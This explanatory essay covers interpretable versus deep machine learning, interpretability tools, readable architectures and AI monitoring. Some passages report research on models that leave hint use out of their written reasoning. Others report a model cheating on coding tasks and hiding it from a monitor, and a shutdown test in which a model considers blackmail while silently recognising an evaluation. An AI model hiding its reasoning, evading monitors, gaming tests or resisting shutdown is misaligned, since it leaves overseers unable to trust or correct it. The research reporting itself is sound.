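The tree has at most 15 questions, and a person answers four of them to reach a result. For the ensemble, the person would have to answer 4,000, which would take more than five hours at five seconds each. The kernel machine compares each new example with stored ones, of which there may be thousands, and adds up the weighted similarities. A language model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, performs roughly one multiplication per weight for every word it writes. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 250 years for each word.

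A model's size affects its interpretability at least as much as its type does. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, meaning simple enough for a person to work through. Lipton argues that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

The table leaves out one advantage of support vector machines, which is that training reliably finds the best solution for the chosen settings, whereas nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem. This reliability helps engineers, but it doesn't help a loan applicant understand why a bank refused them.

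### Opacity before 2012

Researchers were already giving up interpretable models for more accurate ones at the turn of the century. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction (Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). He preferred his own random forests, which combine many trees, and regarded support vector machines as more accurate than neural networks. He also reported that doctors could interpret simple statistical models but not "a black box containing fifty trees hooked together". In 2007 a team from AT&T Labs blended 107 sets of predictions to take the lead in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings.

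The support vector machines that won the ImageNet contests in 2010 and 2011 were linear, so each input had a single weight. But the inputs were hundreds of thousands of numbers summarising small patterns of light and dark, and nobody could have said what most of them stood for. Lipton argues that linear models in general often need heavily engineered inputs to compete with deep networks, and so lose the readable parts that were their main attraction. A deep network at least starts from pixels or words that people recognise.

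In speech recognition, the first deep networks replaced only the component that scored sounds. Recognizers kept using hidden Markov models, whose states represent parts of speech sounds, for several years. The change was therefore smaller at first than a switch from interpretable to uninterpretable systems.

Symbolic AI also had difficulties at scale. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's computer needed. In 1987, Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. The system still performed well, but its engineers found it increasingly difficult to change.

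People could read any one of those rules. But a rule fires only when the program's memory contains the right facts, and other rules put many of those facts there, so editing one rule can change what others do. The 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise notes that a person can't work out the decision by thought alone when there are a very large number of simple rules.

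### What the parts meant

Even so, an engineer who found a wrong rule in XCON could read it, correct it and explain the correction to a colleague. MYCIN, a medical expert system built at Stanford University in the 1970s, could list the rules behind any conclusion, and the list was an exact record of what the program had done. The list did not always include the reasons for the rules. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, cited a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but the program did not include this reason.

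Deep networks lack even this degree of interpretability. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a problem called polysemanticity, so researchers can't simply label them one by one. If a network makes an error about tetracycline when assessing a patient, no single weight corresponds to that error, and changing one weight may affect thousands of unrelated answers.

Koch and Peterson are therefore right that the field lost explainability, if explainability means having parts that people can inspect and dispute. The loss is greatest when deep learning is compared with rules, small trees and Bayesian networks. It is much smaller compared with support vector machines with engineered inputs or blends of a hundred predictors, the kinds of system that deep learning overtook while large firms were investing in it.

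### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the assumption that people must choose between accuracy and interpretability. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as these rules, which a program called CORELS learned from the data:

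1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the smallest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

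The user chooses λ (lambda), the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules that gets 33% of cases wrong scores 0.36, and a list of ten that gets 31% wrong scores 0.41. Lower scores are better, so CORELS ranks the shorter list higher. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses mathematical results to discard most of them without examining them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

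Models with fewer inputs also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with entries only for age, sex and earlier offences.

COMPAS, however, is a poor example of deep learning's faults. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The company keeps it secret because few customers would pay for three rules that anyone can copy. It profits from secrecy without needing a huge dataset or a data centre. This commercial pressure against readable models is separate from the one critics of the largest technology companies describe.

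Credit scoring provides better evidence. In 2018 the scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it. One team instead submitted an interpretable model, which performed as well as the opaque ones and won a prize from the company. FICO itself had plenty of data but used a simple statistical method, and had said this was partly because people could interpret it.

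Being able to read a model can also help people improve it. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, performance on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1% between methods. The team gained more by showing readable models to power engineers, who spotted errors in the data.

Rudin attributes such ties to what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, meaning that many different models often fit a dataset almost equally well. If the set of good models is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which the set must include one.

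Randomness in the outcomes, or noise, makes such ties more likely. Suppose even the best possible model would be right about only 70% of defendants, because the rest depends on chance. In a test on 1,000 people, its measured accuracy would typically vary by about 1.4 percentage points from sample to sample, so a model that is one point worse would be hard to tell apart from it. If the best model were right 99% of the time, the variation would be only 0.3 points. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that analysts who see complicated models fail on new cases choose from a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are good.

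The argument shows that a simple model is likely to exist, but that model may be hard to find and may not use factors people find meaningful. Rudin also wrote in 2025 that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, but the recent success of pretrained networks on tabular data makes that claim harder to defend.

### Photographs and sentences

Rudin accepts that images are different. If a photograph shows a chair, the correct label is always "chair", so chance doesn't hold accuracy to a low level, and better methods can keep outperforming others. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, suggests a rule of thumb that if several very different methods perform about equally well, a simple and accurate model may well exist. The deep network won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, so the rule gives no reason to expect such a model for that task.

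The inputs are another obstacle. A decision tree for medical records can split on blood pressure, but a tree for photographs would have to split on whether the pixel in row 40, column 112 is brighter than some value. A person could follow every step by which such a tree identifies a chair and still learn nothing about chairs. Rudin's group has trained image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and are about as accurate as the networks they were built from, but these are still deep networks.

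Rudin also classes language as free of noise, which is doubtful for language models, since several different words could follow almost any sentence. The argument also requires that simple models can approximate complicated ones, and models of language that people can read, such as tables of three-word sequences, perform far worse than a modern network. Rudin's evidence therefore supports the premise of comparable performance in courts, credit and much of medicine, but offers little support for it in the tasks that made deep learning famous.

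### Reading a trained network

If capable image and language systems have to be deep networks, understanding them depends on studying them after training. Researchers have made progress at this, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained and are hard to apply to the largest models. It also calls the assumption that understanding a system makes it safer "largely untested".

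Much of the work concerns activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each stage. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that breaks an activation down into a few features from a large learned dictionary. One feature might respond to mentions of Paris. This avoids some of the difficulty of interpreting polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. But the autoencoder only approximates the original network, and two networks can compute the same output in different ways. Barez and colleagues warn that the original may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the approximation.

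A newer tool turns activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of a language model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The tool scores between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy.

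It has already helped researchers trace a fault in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model began its answer, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. There they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

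But the training does not check whether the descriptions are true. They often contained false statements about the text, and the rate stayed about the same as training continued. They were more reliable on broad themes than on details. To test whether the descriptions reflect what causes the model's output, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in one, converted the edited description back into numbers, and inserted those numbers into the model as it wrote a rhyme. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

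Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Would this change your answer?*, using everyday behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. They then asked AI agents to predict the effects of many such edits. Agents that could use text descriptions, sparse autoencoders or a third activation-reading tool did no better than agents that only read the conversation. When an edit mattered, the text descriptions explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, but those tests used models that researchers had trained to hide something.

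Some of these faults can be reduced. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding true statements near the end of training, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague. They also found that longer training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks, such as revealing when a passage was written, even while it gets better at rebuilding activations. The information that helps most with rebuilding activations is not always what an auditor needs. Describing every step of a long conversation also still takes too much computation.

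*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a model's weights instead of its activations. The method splits the weights into small pieces so that only a few matter for any given input. To check this, it switches off the pieces that should not matter, in the combinations most likely to spoil the output. The researchers could interpret many of the pieces, and they rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts words about emotion. This is close to how an engineer could edit a rule in XCON. But the model had only four layers and 67 million weights, less than a hundredth of the 8 billion in the model that Bazzani and Mossing studied.

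### Who pays for this research

Large AI firms are among the main funders of mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's staff developed the text-description tool, and its fellowship programme supported Karvonen and Bazzani. Google DeepMind also has researchers in the field, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists interpretability among the "enablers" that can strengthen the company's other safety measures. Public agencies also fund some of this work. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges support from the US National Institutes of Health, the Air Force and DARPA.

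This spending contradicts the idea that the firms don't care whether anyone understands their systems, but it is compatible with the entrenchment version of the claim. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a deep network gains more from a way to inspect it than from a readable replacement. Mechanistic interpretability makes existing networks easier to trust, and so more valuable. A company that sincerely wanted safe systems and expected deep networks to remain dominant would fund the same research, so the motive can't be inferred from the spending. By comparison, Rudin's 2018 paper acknowledges public agencies and foundations but no technology company.

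Companies' control over access may matter more than their motives. Researchers need a model's activations to use these tools, and companies usually keep those of their best models private. Outsiders therefore work mostly on smaller models with published weights and can't repeat a company's study of its flagship. A company could also withhold embarrassing results, though there is some evidence against a strong bias of this kind. Three of the four researchers who found that the tools gave no help with everyday behaviour worked at Anthropic, which had developed one of those tools.

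Commercial choices can accidentally make networks easier to study. In a transformer, units called attention heads determine which earlier words the model uses. Google researchers proposed grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their calculations, to make models cheaper to run. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared six models and found that those with this design concentrated the behaviours it examined in one or two heads, whereas models of similar size with the standard design spread them widely. The type of attention was a better predictor than model size of how traceable a behaviour was, though six models are too few to be conclusive.

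### Reasoning in writing

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Anyone can read it without special tools, which makes these models legible in a way that support vector machines and boosted ensembles never were. A language model can also write about almost anything, while MYCIN's rules covered only what its designers had thought to include. But those rules were exact, and a language model's account may leave out what actually decided its answer.

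Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models tended to choose A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

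Later models also leave things out of their written reasoning. In a safety test described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But descriptions of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Such descriptions are often wrong, so one example would prove little. But they mentioned evaluation more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers rewrote a test to be more realistic. Both patterns held even where the written reasoning almost never mentioned evaluation.

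A July 2026 paper, summarised in RSS Parrot's feed of Anthropic's research, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, may help to explain such omissions. According to the summary, Claude can report on and reason with a small set of its internal representations, while much more of its processing is automatic. If so, its written reasoning would be incomplete even when honest.

Training can make models more likely to disclose their use of hints, but the improvement may not carry over to other situations. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 points on a more general set.

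A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished this kind of reasoning from reasoning that justifies an answer the model could have given anyway. They found that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor on problems hard enough to require written steps. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in the same year that a monitoring model detected another model's cheating on programming tasks far more often when it could read that model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they trained the model with too strong a penalty based on the monitor's verdicts, it kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

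## Architectures built to be easier to understand or check, and their cost

Researchers can try to build a network that is easier to inspect or check from the start, rather than rely on studying it after training. The compute these designs need varies greatly. One start-up's language model scores within about 10% of similar models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute, while OpenAI's most readable transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability. Most of these designs are themselves deep learning, and nobody has yet trained one with the resources used for a leading commercial model.

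### What makes an architecture friendlier to alignment

An alignment-friendlier architecture is a system design meant to make a model's goals, reasoning or limits easier to inspect, verify or control. A design can have any of the properties below without the others.

| Property | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Readable internal parts | A person reads a part, predicts what changing it will do, and is right |
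| Knowledge kept apart from goals | Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it |
| Provable bounds | A small independent program can check a proof that the system stays within a stated limit |
| Inspectable reasoning | The answer depends on the written steps, so changing a step can change the answer |

Interpretability alone doesn't make a system safe. If a bank's lending program contains the rule "if the applicant is over 60, refuse", anyone can read the rule, but the program will keep refusing older applicants until somebody with authority changes it. However, a proof that a medical pump never delivers more than 5 millilitres an hour protects patients even if nobody can understand the network that controls the pump.

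### Concept-based language models

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. To identify a bird, a network first turns the picture into scores for human concepts such as "red wings" and "hooked beak", and a simple formula turns those scores into a species. If a shadow has produced a high score for "red wings", a person can set that score to zero and see whether the predicted species changes.

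Language is harder, because nobody has a list of every concept a text might involve. The start-up Guide Labs made one for its model Steerling-8B. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's software attached hundreds of millions of tags to documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and used these to label some 11 billion passages of training text. The researchers checked a sample of the concept names by showing people the words typical of each concept and asking them to rate how well different names fit, from 1 to 5. The software's names averaged 3.98, names suggested by other people averaged 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72.

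An ordinary language model turns a text into a list of numbers, h, and its last layer converts h into a score for each word that might come next. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The unnamed concepts are a much larger set that the model learns on its own. Because the last layer only multiplies and adds, each word's score is the sum of the three parts' contributions. Suppose the word "guilty" gets 2.1 points from named concepts such as "criminal trials", 1.4 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction comes from both kinds of concept together, which here would be 3.5 out of 4.0, or 87.5%. Named concepts alone would account for only 2.1 out of 4.0, or about 53%.

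The training labels apply to whole passages, so the model has to learn which words express a concept. If it gives three words probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 of expressing "criminal trials", the passage's probability, meaning the chance that at least one of them does, is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 78%. Training raises this probability if the passage has the label and lowers it if it doesn't.

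The split is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, because the remainder is defined as whatever is left of h after subtracting the concepts. The sum would therefore be exact even if the concepts meant nothing. To make the model's predictions depend on the concepts, the researchers randomly switch off the remainder during training. An ordinary opaque transformer still computes h, so a reader can see that "criminal trials" raised the score of "guilty", but not how the network concluded that the text was about a trial.

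*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model's February release, also says the model can trace each piece of output to its training data. To do this, the system searches for training passages that resemble the output. Resemblance can help an investigator find a bad source, but it doesn't show that the passage caused the output.

The concepts do let people change what the model writes. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a prompt that led the model to write instructions for making explosives. Guide Labs staff identified the concepts behind the answer and suppressed them without retraining the model. However, subtracting a concept also raises the scores of words that the concept normally makes less likely. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. They now lower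 only the scores of words that the concept favours.

The concept layer makes up about 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million weights but only 4% in Steerling, which has 8 billion. The list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the network grows, so Madsen and colleagues expect the share to fall below 1% in the largest models. Their comparison with other companies' models is encouraging, but it can't isolate the effect of the concept layer because those models also differ in data and design.

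For a fairer comparison, they trained small models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of compute. The layer changed the exponents of the scaling laws by a small, fixed amount, and they concluded that the performance penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale. But a fixed difference in exponents means that the penalty does grow, though slowly. Suppose loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.050) without the layer and C^(−0.048) with it, where C is compute. The model with the layer then falls another 1.4% behind with every thousandfold increase in compute, which would be easy to accept.

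All four of the researchers' interpretability measures improved with scale. They test whether the concept layer works as designed, for instance whether it detects the right concepts in new text. None tests whether a person can predict the model's behaviour from the concepts, which proved difficult with the tools for interpreting ordinary networks.

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that Guide Labs trains the model on the same labels that people later use to inspect it. The concepts might then look readable without influencing the model's decisions. The design partly addresses this, since every concept's contribution goes into the final score. But the important information could still reach the output through the unnamed concepts, or through a named concept that has come to mean something other than its label.

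Guide Labs has done all this with little money by industry standards. Pulse 2.0's *Guide Labs* reports a first funding round of $9 million.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so tracing a calculation means following thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They started with a full network and removed connections gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

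The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a second program removed as much of the network as it could while keeping the model good at the task. The remaining part, called a circuit, had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuit in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

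The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The researchers took about a day to work out each of three such circuits by hand.

Researchers understood one of those circuits well enough to predict when it would fail. To determine how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and cause errors, and it did. Very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so the small circuit had revealed a weakness in networks that nobody could interpret.

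A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have a meaning of their own, far more than in ordinary models.

Readability and ability still conflict somewhat. Removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse, and training on more text improves the predictions but generally makes the circuits larger. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but the researchers have not yet managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

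### What a hundredfold cost would mean

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The table applies those multiples to a hypothetical model that takes $300 million and three months to train and costs one cent per answer.

| | Ordinary model | Sparse, at 100 times | Sparse, at 1,000 times |
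|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $300 million | $30 billion | $300 billion |
| Training time on the same machines | 3 months | 25 years | 250 years |
| Cost of one answer | 1 cent | $1 | $10 |
| Cost of a billion answers | $10 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |

A company might conceivably pay a very high training cost once, but it would pay the extra running cost with every answer. On the original budget of $300 million, it would get a sparse model about as capable as an ordinary one that cost between $300,000 and $3 million. These figures assume the multiple stays the same as models grow, which nobody has tested.

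Much of the waste comes from multiplying by zero. The fast units on graphics chips work on solid blocks of numbers, and letting them process the zeros is usually quicker than picking out the other weights. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. With only one weight in 1,000 left, skipping the zeros would still be faster in principle, since the chip would do a thousandth of the work at about a sixteenth of the speed. But to decide which weights to keep at each training step, the program also has to calculate updates for the ones that are currently zero.

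Gao and colleagues think better software could make sparse networks more efficient, and say they put research speed ahead of efficiency. However, they argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks could not match ordinary chips, because it would need extra space for wiring between arbitrary points. Hooker's hardware lottery therefore explains only part of this inefficiency.

OpenAI's researchers don't expect to build leading models this way. They hope to make readable models about as capable as GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, and use them to help understand ordinary networks. In one experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between the two. They changed the unit in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, then translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to use a single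 quotation mark where a double one belonged.

### Networks paired with proof checkers

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with a program that follows explicit rules. In one common form, the network generates answers and the other program checks them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, from 2024, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The network generates steps, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and training reinforces the choices that led to complete proofs. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a result equivalent to a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions then took up to three days, whereas human contestants have nine hours in total.

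Developers can check software in the same way. If an AI model writes a program to sort a list of numbers, a proof can show that the program works on every possible list, while ordinary tests try only some. David Dalrymple was directing a British research programme on the subject when he wrote ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He argues that proof checkers are also good for training, because it is much harder for a model to cheat when its code has to be correct in all cases.

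The guarantee covers only what is in the specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. If the specification for the sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The omission is easy to notice for sorting, but nobody has a comparable specification for honest advice or a fair loan decision.

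Proofs can also cover physical systems. Suppose a controller halves any deviation x from a power grid's proper frequency every second, and let V = x². A second later, V is (x/2)², a quarter of its earlier value. V falls from every starting point, so the deviation can never grow. Checking this takes a line of algebra, but finding a suitable V for a real grid can be extremely hard, especially if a neural network controls it. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme plan from May 2026, Ammann proposes using AI models to search for such functions and a small, trusted program to check them.

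This approach provides provable bounds without requiring an interpretable network, because the checker examines only the network's output. It therefore doesn't compete with deep learning, and it becomes more useful as networks get better at finding proofs.

### Safeguarded AI's change of course

The plan belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. When the programme began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper". A gatekeeper for a power grid, for example, would test each proposed action against a mathematical model of the grid and allow it only with a proof that the chance of a blackout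 stayed below an agreed limit.

ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop machine-learning systems for this work. In November 2025 it cancelled that part of the programme, just before applications closed. Dalrymple said that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities a specialised team would have developed were likely to appear soon anyway. He had already thought that probably no applicant would succeed. The money went into software tools for writing and checking proofs, which ARIA will release for free so that AI companies can use them to train their models.

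ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as supply chains and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. As of late 2026, the programme is developing its tools and funding teams to verify security-critical software, and it is due to end in 2027. It is not building a rival model, so there is no loss in performance to compare with the others.

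### Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit that the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, is trying to separate knowledge from goals in AI. Today's language models learn to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that both kinds of training can give a model goals that nobody specified. For example, a model may learn to protect itself by imitating people and to flatter by seeking approval. Their alternative, Scientist AI, works in three stages.

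The system begins by recording who said what. If somebody writes on a forum that ginger tea cures colds, it stores the statement "a forum user claimed that ginger tea cures colds". It stores only things like direct measurements, calculation results and proved statements as plain facts.

A network called the Predictor then estimates how likely it is that a statement is true, given all these records. Suppose the Predictor starts with a 1% probability that ginger tea cures colds, and that people would post the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. After reading the post, the probability should be

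(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 2%

A model that imitates the forum would learn to repeat the claim, whereas the Predictor learns mainly that people make it. For harder questions, another component suggests hypotheses in ordinary language, such as "most colds end within ten days without treatment", and the Predictor estimates the probability that each is true. People can read these hypotheses, but a neural network still produces the probabilities.

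In the last stage, separate code determines whether to release the answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm with and without an answer, then compares the logarithms of the odds. If those probabilities are 2% and 1%, the logarithms differ by about 0.7, and the system would withhold the answer if its designers had set the limit at 0.5.

The most important restriction is that training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. If developers trained a model by checking its public forecasts of bank failures, it could learn that forecasting a failure starts a panic, which makes the forecast come true. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of records, so training doesn't reward it for causing the events it predicts.

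Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They consider harms that would require many coordinated wrong answers. As a rough illustration, if a harm required 40 particular answers to be wrong in the same direction, and each had an independent one-in-two chance, the probability would be 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Real errors are not independent, since a bias in the data can affect thousands of answers at once. The proof doesn't rely on this simple independence assumption, but it does assume that dangerous Predictors are rare among all the possible ones and that training doesn't accidentally make them more likely.

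The argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger systems that use the Predictor to pursue goals. Bengio and colleagues have listed requirements for the first stage but have not published a finished method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, in the sense that the same training objective serves both. The proof does not show that Scientist AI would perform as well as a commercial model, and LawZero has not published a comparison. The restriction on training also rules out rewarding a model for achieving results in the world, which is how companies train many of their agents.

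LawZero has much more money than it did at first. It started with nearly $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). The chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026). That September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada. LawZero proposes monitoring other companies' AI models and blocking harmful actions as one of the system's first uses.

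### What the deficits say about equal investment

The claim that readable alternatives would have matched deep learning with similar investment gets only limited support from these designs.

| Design | Largest version | Measured cost | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion weights | Scores within about 10% of models that used 2–16 times the compute | Start-up with a $9 million first round |
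| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute | OpenAI |
| AlphaProof | Olympiad problems | Up to three days per problem | Google |
| Safeguarded AI | Tools for proofs, no model of its own | None published | UK government, £59 million |
| Scientist AI | Design and proofs, with parts in development | None published | Donors, then up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany |

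Steerling, the sparse transformers and AlphaProof are all neural networks, and Scientist AI would rely on one. Their success would show that deep learning can be easier to inspect or check than it usually is. It would provide little evidence about whether decision trees or Bayesian networks could have learned to recognise photographs, as the original claim requires.

None of them has had the resources of a leading model either. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each piece of text, so Steerling, with 8 billion weights and 1.35 trillion pieces of text, needed about 6.5 × 10²² calculations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023, which is some 300 times as many.

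A new design also lacks the years of tuning behind ordinary transformers, so an early gap in performance may shrink. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The researchers who introduced the method in 2014 did not claim that its images were better than those of existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that their paper was strong enough for the conference. The paper became one of the most cited in machine learning. However, Lotfi and colleagues chose this and their other examples in hindsight, from methods that had succeeded.

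The reason for a deficit is therefore more informative than its size. Steerling's deficit seems to come largely from a small budget, and its concept layer takes up a smaller share of the model as the model grows, so more investment could plausibly close most of the gap. The sparse transformers' deficit comes partly from immature software and partly from the physical difficulty of moving scattered numbers around a chip, which money can't remove entirely.

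Safeguarded AI is harder to classify. ARIA, a public agency, had money for an alternative line of machine learning but withdrew it because mainstream models were improving so fast. This resembles entrenchment, since the leaders' progress discouraged investment in alternatives. But ARIA wanted a network that could use its proof tools, and ordinary models were learning to do that, so funding a separate network would have been wasteful.

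Scientist AI should provide a better test. The commitment from Canada and Germany is comparable to the cost of developing one leading model, though it also has to cover staff and several years of research. If LawZero builds a Predictor that roughly matches commercial models at answering scientific questions, that would be good evidence that money was the main obstacle for at least one safer design.

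### Reasoning in hidden states

Other researchers are developing designs that would make models harder to inspect. A language model that reasons in writing has to compress its internal state into one word at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words or word fragments, each choice carries at most 17 bits of information. An internal state of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold about 65,000 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. A model that could pass the whole state to its next step might reason better or faster, but people would no longer have written reasoning to read.

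Shibo Hao and colleagues, at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, tested a method called Coconut in 2024. It feeds the model's internal state straight back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. They trained a small model, GPT-2, both ways.

| Task | Accuracy with written reasoning | Accuracy with hidden reasoning | Average steps, written | Average steps, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
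| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 42.9% | 34.1% | 25.0 | 8.2 |
| Logic puzzles that need planning (ProsQA) | 77.5% | 97.0% | 49.4 | 14.2 |

Hidden reasoning did worse than written reasoning at mathematics but much better at the puzzles, apparently because one internal state can represent several possible next moves, while a written step usually commits the model to one. It also took less than a third as many steps on both tasks, which would save money for a company that answers millions of questions a day.

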